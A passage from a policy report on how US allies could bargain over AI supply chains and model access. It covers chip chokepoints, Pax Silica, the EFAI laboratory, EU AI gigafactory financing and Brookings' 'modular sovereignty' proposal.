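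Spending shares can mislead, though. A ministry that spends 15 percent of its AI budget on a domestic translator is no safer if its cyber defenders lose access to their model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* advises governments to weigh how hard a technology would be to replace and how much it matters to security and the economy. By that test, an ally should diversify in cyber defence before translation, even though translation is much easier to diversify.

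### What the United States needs from allies

Only the Dutch company ASML can build the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors for these machines. South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, though the American company Micron makes it too. Japanese companies supply wafers and most of the advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing chips.

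The times in the table are rough judgements based on how chipmakers use each product.

| Supply | When withholding it would hurt | Who else would suffer | Reach of US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | A year or more for new machines; weeks or months if maintenance stopped | ASML, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea | Long, because the machines contain American technology |
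| German mirrors | Many months, once ASML ran short | Zeiss, ASML and all ASML's customers | Mostly indirect, through ASML's machines |
| Korean memory | Weeks or months, as stocks ran out | Samsung, SK hynix, and buyers of AI chips everywhere | Considerable, because the factories use American equipment |
| Japanese materials | Weeks or months, as stocks ran out | Japanese suppliers, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea | Shorter, though American tariffs could hit the suppliers |

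Memory is probably the strongest of the four as a threat, because AI processors cannot ship without it. But allies need those processors too. If South Korea withheld memory from Nvidia, it would delay its own data centres and Japan's Noetra as well as American data centres. Lithography is harder to use against the United States, because most of the machines that print AI chips are in Taiwan.

US export rules can stop ASML from selling to China but cannot force it to deliver a machine to Arizona. But if the Dutch government blocked the delivery, Washington could withhold American components, including light-source parts that ASML makes in San Diego.

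Model access can end much faster, as the June order showed. No ally could do comparable harm in an evening by withholding a supply, and withholding most supplies could do little harm within the 18 days the suspension lasted.

### Why threats are hard to use

China has shown that a country can use a chokepoint to put pressure on the United States. It processes about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets, cars and missiles, and it restricted exports of some of them in April 2025. Froman writes in *America is risking its biggest asset* that the threat helped push Washington to abandon a 145 percent tariff. Unlike China, the Netherlands and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence, so their governments would have to consider how a trade fight might affect their military alliances with the United States.

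Brookings recommends against using allied supplies to apply pressure. It thinks Washington might respond even if allies only built up independent AI capacity, by attaching conditions to processor licences, tightening the terms of cloud contracts, using security ties to discourage them, or imposing tariffs on chips and chip-making equipment. It still thinks mutual dependence should encourage restraint on all sides. That seems right for chip supplies, but the dependence was already mutual in June 2026 and did not prevent the export order.

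A threat also loses value once a country carries it out, because the target looks for other suppliers or routes. Froman reports that about 40 percent of the region's crude oil now avoids the Strait of Hormuz, up from 17 percent before the war with Iran. In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chip-making materials to South Korea, a fellow US ally, during a dispute over wartime labour. South Korean factories kept running while the government paid for domestic substitutes, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

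Several allies would have to act together to put much pressure on Washington, and Europe is badly organised for this. EU governments issue export licences themselves, while the Union handles trade policy. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, from Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, argues that this division of powers stops the EU from building chokepoints of its own. It also warns of an "economic security dilemma", in which each country's attempt to protect itself makes others feel less safe and respond in kind. China's export-control institutions, for example, closely resemble American ones. An allied threat against Washington could start the same cycle inside the alliance.

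Washington can also bypass a government by pressing its companies. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of ASML, where the United States could press either the company or the Dutch government to stop sales to China. A company deciding whether to give in considers only its own losses. If it drops a Chinese technology, that technology becomes less useful to other firms, which then find it harder to resist. A government takes the effect on other firms into account, but it also faces threats against every part of its economy.

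Allied governments should agree on terms before their companies negotiate separately. If each hospital or bank accepts a clause that lets an American supplier withdraw without notice, none of them has much reason to hold out for better terms, and soon every local software firm will build on the same service. A government negotiating for all of them could at least ask for a notice period.

Allies can bargain more easily by offering cooperation that Washington already wants than by threatening a cutoff. The United States wants ASML to stop selling its older deep ultraviolet machines to China as well. The Netherlands could agree in return for guaranteed model access, although China might retaliate by withholding rare earths. But the Dutch may not be able to offer this for long. Congress is advancing the MATCH Act, which aims to stop ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling such equipment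 to China. If it becomes law, Washington may get most of what it wants without giving anything in return.

### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The main forum for allied AI supplies is Pax Silica, which the United States launched on 12 December 2025. It is meant to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing, infrastructure and models, and to make members harder for China to pressure. According to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), representatives of countries including Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Singapore and Israel joined Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, at the launch. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed early in 2026.

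By September there were 24 signatories. The EU joined in late June, after initial opposition from France. The order that cut Europeans off from Anthropic's models had come within the previous two weeks, but it evidently did not deter the EU. Brookings sees the early Japanese and Korean signatures as a sign that allies still turn to a Washington-led framework when they have none of their own.

The Pax Silica Declaration is a political statement with no binding duties, so a member that withholds memory chips or model access breaks no treaty. This makes the declaration easy to join, but it gives a Japanese ministry no right to keep using an American model. In the terms of Clayton and colleagues' framework, Washington could have used Pax Silica to limit its own power, but so far it has not.

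On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would ask more of members. It was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, an American-led declaration from June. They include Japan, Australia and South Korea, according to Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side in the AI race* (2026). The letter, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, says "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It says countries that sign Pax Silica cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own."

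TechCentral's *Leaked letter reveals US plan to split the world's AI alliances* (2026) reports on a draft State Department letter that would exclude countries from the American-led coalition if they join China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The immediate cause was Xi Jinping's launch of the Chinese organisation in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send it or whether officials might change it first.

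The draft does not name China, so Brookings points out that "duplicative initiatives" could include projects unrelated to China, such as its own proposal for Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool AI capacity. The American official who spoke to Reuters described the letter as being about the race with China, so its drafters more likely meant the narrower reading. But allies would have to follow the wording, whatever the drafters meant. It would be much easier to object to an agreement among allies to buy each other's AI before American products than to a shared research computer, which would be hard to describe as conflicting with American expectations.

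The Atlantic Council argues that Washington should welcome allied contributions because they strengthen the American AI stack in weak spots such as chip manufacturing and open-source models. If the State Department sent the letter unchanged, an ally could reasonably ask the department to confirm in writing that such contributions are not "duplicative".

### Agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea

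In 2025 the United States also signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with Britain (18 September), Japan (28 October) and South Korea (29 October). All three cover AI and quantum computing, among other fields, and promise cooperation on research, standards and secure supply chains. They are memoranda of understanding, which state intentions but create no legal obligations.

The British agreement shows how little such a document may guarantee. Under its terms, it depended on progress on a wider trade deal. In December 2025 the United States suspended it because American officials were unhappy with the trade talks. They wanted Britain to change its digital services tax and food standards, and British AI researchers had no part in either dispute.

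Linking technology to food standards made sense for Washington because Britain wanted the technology agreement, which let Washington press it on food. Britain could in principle make its own trade concessions depend on access to models. But a British minister would find it hard to defend to voters a deal that lowered food standards in return for earlier access to software.

None of the three agreements prevented or softened the June order. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, and Commerce treated Japanese and Korean users like all other foreign users. A more useful agreement would specify what happens to existing users when Washington restricts a model. For example, it could require 30 days' notice except in an emergency, or let named hospitals and security agencies keep their access while the two governments talk.

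### Does mutual dependence protect allies?

Anton Leicht doubts that any middle power could pay for a frontier project alone and argues for deeper mutual dependence between the United States and its allies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, warns that the dependence is one-sided.

Closer ties improve an ally's bargaining position when they give its partner more to lose from a quarrel. A long contract under which SK hynix supplies memory to American data centres gives Washington more to lose from a quarrel with Seoul, and so helps Korea bargain. Moving all of a Korean ministry's records to an American model also deepens the relationship, but it gives Seoul more to lose and does not improve Korea's position.

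Allies have more bargaining power in a long dispute than in a short one. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning holds over 18 days, because access to a model can be cut off in an evening and withholding allied supplies works too slowly to restore it. Over two years the two sides are more evenly matched. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and would struggle to fill them without Korean memory and chips made with Dutch machines, so they would have good reason to press their government for a settlement.

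Leicht's approach is therefore better suited to negotiating long-term terms than to surviving a sudden cutoff. An ally can follow it in chips, where the United States needs foreign suppliers, while keeping a fallback model for essential services. The fallback also strengthens the ally's bargaining position, because a government whose hospitals can work without the American model for six months has time for its own slower threat to take effect.

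## How allies build AI together

An ally can set up a fallback model alone, but training a strong model costs far more, so some governments have begun to share the expense. In December 2026 seven EU states announced a joint AI laboratory, and 18 EU states have agreed to buy computing power together. EU states cooperate much less with allies outside the EU, and most of the money announced depends on decisions that governments and companies have yet to make.

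### What sharing solves and what it adds

Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or ten do. Suppose, to use invented figures, that training costs €2 billion and running the model for one country's users costs €100 million a year. A country acting alone would pay €2.1 billion in the first year, while each of ten partners splitting the training cost equally would pay €300 million. The partners save only on training, because each still needs chips to serve its own users.

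A joint project also brings more customers. A developer can borrow against orders from ten governments, but would find it hard to do so with one health ministry's contract. A joint project also keeps skilled people together. Few engineers have managed a training run on tens of thousands of chips, and splitting those engineers among seven national laboratories would leave each with only a handful.

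Sharing works less well as insurance against losing access to foreign AI, because an export order like the one in June cuts off every ally at once. If seven countries shared a reserve data centre big enough for one of them, they would all need it at the same time. They would do better to train a model together and each keep a copy on their own servers.

Partners also have to agree on who hosts the computers, who leads, which companies get the work and who may use the results. Disputes over such questions stopped work on Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, for half of 2005. A six-month delay would do more harm to an AI project, because the best open-weight models are only three to six months behind the closed ones.

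### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven NATO members (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. EFAI will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, but not all of this is cash. Libnanews reports that private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The partners include the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket Lidl. The announcement does not specify each company's contribution or how much cash the laboratory will receive. Part of the €800 million could therefore be time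 on AMD's chips, at a value AMD helped to set.

EFAI will consist of a public consortium and a non-profit company owned by the consortium. The consortium will collect computing time from the member states, and the company will run the laboratory, hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among the projects. Leaving these decisions to the company should make it harder for a government to demand that its own universities get back as much computing time as it contributed. But the states have not said which sites will provide the time or how much each state will give, and their formal participation depends on national procedures, according to Teleborsa's *Tech Creators, a Parigi la roadmap Ue per l'AI industriale* (2026). The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research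 lab*.

The seven states are considering a contribution of 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour of running a GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models. The contribution equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously (100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). The table compares this with other projects, though newer chips do much more work than older ones.

| Computing resource | Number of AI chips |
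|---|---|
| Motif, the South Korean start-up | 768 |
| EFAI's public computing time, if the states approve it | About 11,400 |
| Mistral's data centre near Paris | 13,800 |
| Japan's Noetra, planned | 27,500 |
| One large EU gigafactory, planned | At least 100,000 |
| xAI's Colossus cluster in Tennessee, early 2025 | About 200,000 |

EFAI would have less than a seventeenth as many chips as a cluster that American developers have surpassed since early 2025. At $4 per GPU-hour, the states' contribution would be worth $400 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every four days in the third quarter of 2026.

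The contribution is large by European standards. In January the EU's joint supercomputers had 30,324 GPUs, with another 27,104 on the way (Axner, 2026). EFAI's share would equal a fifth of the total. But several research teams would have to split it, and an experiment that needs 10,000 chips at once would run much worse on 2,000 chips in each of five countries.

EFAI will probably work on new learning methods, simulation, tools for scientific research and models of the physical world, which predict, for example, what happens to a stack of boxes when a robot pulls one out. It does not aim to copy today's leading models. The founders want to fund work that is too big for a university team and too far from commercial use for most investors.

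However, investors have already backed some of this work. AMI Labs, a Paris start-up led by Meta's former AI chief Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion for models of the physical world, according to IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026). That is about as much as the budget for EFAI's whole first phase, and the two will compete for some of the same researchers. EFAI will need to offer them something AMI Labs does not, such as freedom to publish or to work on problems with no obvious product.

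Looking for new methods is still a better use of 11,400 chips than training a weaker version of an American model, but it will not give a ministry anything to use in the next cutoff. If the laboratory publishes a better method openly, American companies with far more chips could be the first to exploit it. The founders favour open science but have not yet decided how to license the results, models or weights.

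### Who carries the risk of the gigafactories

The EU's other main project provides computing power for companies, researchers and public bodies to rent. In February 2025 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", which are very large data centres. She called the plan "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025). CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that many states pay for together.

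The tender that followed on 30 July 2026 spreads the money much more widely. It offers support for up to seven gigafactories, which the EU expects to be in at least seven member states, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000. Together, the seven would have at least 600,000 chips, while the largest of the EU's existing "AI factories" have around 25,000 each, according to a presentation by Cordova Morey. The chips will still be foreign, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get them.

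Avcioglu (2026) reports in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* that the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion for the gigafactories and hope to attract at least €20 billion of private money. They promise to buy computing time once a site is running, but private companies have to finance the site until then, including its construction.

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains the terms on which the EU and participating states would buy computing time from the gigafactories. The EU can spend up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the states must at least match what it spends. If a site costs €5 billion, including €3.5 billion for computing equipment, the EU could buy up to €595 million of computing time. If it buys that much and the states only match it, the owners would have to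 earn back the remaining €3.8 billion, plus the cost of electricity and staff, from other customers.

Taxpayers lose little if a site is never finished. If it opens but attracts few customers, the owners bear most of the loss, although governments might also have paid for computing hours they cannot use. The owners also carry a political risk, because the EU has committed only €1 billion of its €5 billion share, and the rest depends on a budget for 2028 onwards that member states have not agreed.

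Three participants in the application process for AI gigafactories describe growing scepticism about the business model, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Industry experts cited in the article say that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender requires an even split between training and running models, but the experts put current demand at about 30 percent training and 70 percent running. Deutsche Telekom sold out its new AI data centre in Munich within months but is still unsure whether a gigafactory would be profitable, according to TelecomTV's *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion*. This suggests that there is demand for AI data centres, but perhaps not for gigafactories on the tender's terms.

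The EU has repeatedly extended the deadline for bids to build AI gigafactories. It was originally 12 November, but the EU extended it in October after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids by then is weak evidence of failure on its own, because bidders often wait until the last days. Bids for medium-sized sites are now due on 4 February 2027, to give governments time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On 25 November the EU moved the deadline for large sites to 30 December, as ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports. Sites have 18 months to open after the contracts are signed, so the first will probably start operating in the second half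 of 2028.

The tender lets large foreign cloud companies become main customers to help fill the sites. The services they run there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty", in the tender's words. Bidders must have a plan to attract a wider range of European customers over time. Until then, Microsoft or Amazon could rent most of a gigafactory, which would create European construction jobs but provide little protection in a cutoff.

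### Money committed and money announced

The Commission also wants to buy shares in European technology companies. On 25 November it proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for large investments in AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies. The fund has a target size of €50 billion but no budget yet, according to TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund*. The Commission wants it running by the start of 2028.

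Mediafax's *Europa versus SUA și China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the Commission hopes to attract up to six euros of other investment for each euro of EU money. If the €50 billion includes that other investment, the EU would need to provide only about €7 billion. European leaders are due to settle the details in February 2027.

The fund could help keep AI companies in European hands, which grants do not do. With a large stake in Aleph Alpha, for example, it could have voted against the sale to Cohere or bought the shares itself. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin research institute cited by Mediafax, warns that public funds of this size can distort the venture capital market. Taxpayers pay if a fund outbids private investors to keep a weak company European.

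On 2 December France's Mistral and the Dutch company ASML, two of eight large companies presenting joint projects in Paris, said they would develop European computing capacity for advanced models. It would be used to train and run models and to host industrial and public services, according to Libnanews' *IA industrielle*. The companies' declaration gives no funding amounts, according to InfoCom's *Κοινή διακήρυξη οκτώ ευρωπαϊκών εταιρειών για τη βιομηχανική AI* (2026). The French presidency published an estimate that all the projects together could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035, but did not explain how it was calculated.

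ASML bought €1.3 billion of shares in Mistral in September 2025, but that money was not set aside for the new project.

| Project | Headline sum | Firmest commitment by 5 December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | More than €1 billion | €800 million in private pledges, partly not in cash | National approval, computing time, licences |
| Gigafactories | €30 billion | €1 billion from the EU, which states must match | Winning bids, private finance, most of the EU money |
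| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | None | A budget and rules |
| Mistral–ASML computing | None published | None published | Costs, customers and sites |

The headline sums total more than €81 billion, but the firm commitments come to about €2.8 billion, including the states' €1 billion for the gigafactories.

### Modular sovereignty

Brookings proposes a wider partnership in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the parts of AI that need scale and keep control of the rest. It calls this "modular sovereignty". The partners could share large training runs, computing, testing and some data. Each country would build its own applications on top, in its own language and under its own rules.

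The Brookings proposal would have members concentrate on AI for factories, robots, power grids, railways and hospitals. American companies are less dominant in these areas than in general-purpose models, and buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Members would keep using American suppliers and would remain in Pax Silica where their interests align with Washington's.

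The plan relies on reciprocal procurement, in which governments promise to buy from one another's companies. Each would commit a fixed share of its spending in areas such as telecommunications and defence for a set number of years. A Korean company could then bid to supply a Polish power grid, and a German one to supply a Korean railway. EU public bodies spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, so half a percent would be €10 billion, as much as all the public money for the gigafactories. Companies could also borrow against binding orders, as Airbus could against airlines' early orders.

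A country or company that contributes money, technology, energy, data or purchases would get matching rights to the shared computers and results. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them. The partners would still have to decide what counts as an equal contribution, which is hard when they must compare, for example, a Polish promise to buy robots with hours of computing.

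Shared models for industry also need data from competing companies. Brookings suggests federated training, in which each factory trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the weights. The raw data stays in the factory, but researchers have sometimes reconstructed training data from these changes, so Honda might still hesitate to join a project with BMW.

Brookings is frank about the plan's weaknesses:

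- **Money.** It would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but existing European and national schemes could provide only tens of billions. Joint EU borrowing could raise more, but would face political and legal obstacles.
- **Chips.** Japan's Noetra, which Brookings suggests as the starting point, will run on Nvidia processors.
- **China.** It accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the partners could not win on price or scale.
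- **Trade law.** World Trade Organization and EU rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers. Security exceptions exist, but do not allow general protectionism.
- **Trust.** EU members compete with one another, and Japan and South Korea have unresolved concerns about sharing technology.

Brookings cites Gaia-X, a European project for a shared data and cloud network, as a warning. Gaia-X spent years on standards but produced no competitor to the American cloud providers, because it had little capital and nobody was responsible for delivering a product. Airbus, by contrast, had capital and customers. EFAI has made a fair start by this test, since one company will run its laboratory, but it has no customers.

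*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign general models because its contributors think that access to the most capable ones will be crucial. It doesn't cover military AI or how to support wider use of AI, whereas Brookings centres its plan on government purchasing.

The two plans have different weaknesses. Guaranteed access depends on the supplier's promise and on Washington's willingness to let the supplier keep it, and the June order showed how quickly that can change. Modular sovereignty would require fewer American promises, though it would still need them for chips, and it would not give a cyber defender a frontier model. A government could combine the two by negotiating for access to frontier models while helping to pay for a shared model that runs its railways.

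The strategy's computing target for Europe and reciprocal procurement would compete for money. The target, 15 percent of the world's computing capacity, would be expensive to reach. The Commission's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, proposed the same share on 30 November, according to Yeni Şafak. Europe could spend heavily on the target and still have few industrial customers. Reciprocal procurement is easier to try on a small scale, because three governments could start with a single type of product, such as software for electricity grids.

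### Who already works together

Cooperation works best inside the EU, where member states already share supercomputers. In June 2026 the Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model that covers all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion parameters (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*). The consortium can use up to 2.5 percent of the shared supercomputers' capacity for a year, according to AI Central. That would be about 1,400 chips, based on the number installed or planned in January. EUROPA addresses a need that all members share, but the model has no published results yet.

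Between the EU and other allies, companies cooperate more than governments do. The British firm Nscale has joined a gigafactory bid with sites in Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* (2026). Samsung and Toyota Ventures invested in AMI Labs. Another example is Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha, though AI Central reports doubts that the company would keep its promises on European sovereignty under foreign ownership. Teleborsa reports that a map of European AI companies at the Paris summit still listed Aleph Alpha.

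The governments of Canada, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU do not appear to have a joint programme to train an AI model. The other four may also find it hard to get European money. When asked which companies could use the new equity fund, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, mentioned EU-controlled entities and "our international partners", but did not say which countries that includes.

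Even EU members do not all join the same projects. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists 18 states that have signed the agreement to buy gigafactory computing together. The Netherlands and Luxembourg, which helped launch EFAI, are not on the list.

The gigafactory tender is the best evidence of rivalry. Spain, Portugal and Italy have each prepared a bid for one of only three large sites on offer. Portugal's government has declared its bid a project of national strategic interest, with a guaranteed grid connection if it wins. In Italy, several cities and regions have come up as possible locations, but state-controlled companies such as TIM, Poste Italiane and Eni dominate the bid, according to Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato* (2026). Romania has run its own selection alongside the EU's and has two offers, according to Antena 3's *Alexandru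 Nazare anunță că România are două oferte* (2026).

Some of this competition is useful because it gives the EU a choice of sites and makes governments find land and electricity early. But it also leads each country to plan for a data centre at home before anyone has decided where the computing would be cheapest or most useful. Portugal and Spain have discussed a joint Iberian bid, and Italy may join with Greece. If they submit joint bids by 30 December, the tender will have pushed some rivals to cooperate, though they will still have to agree where to put the chips.
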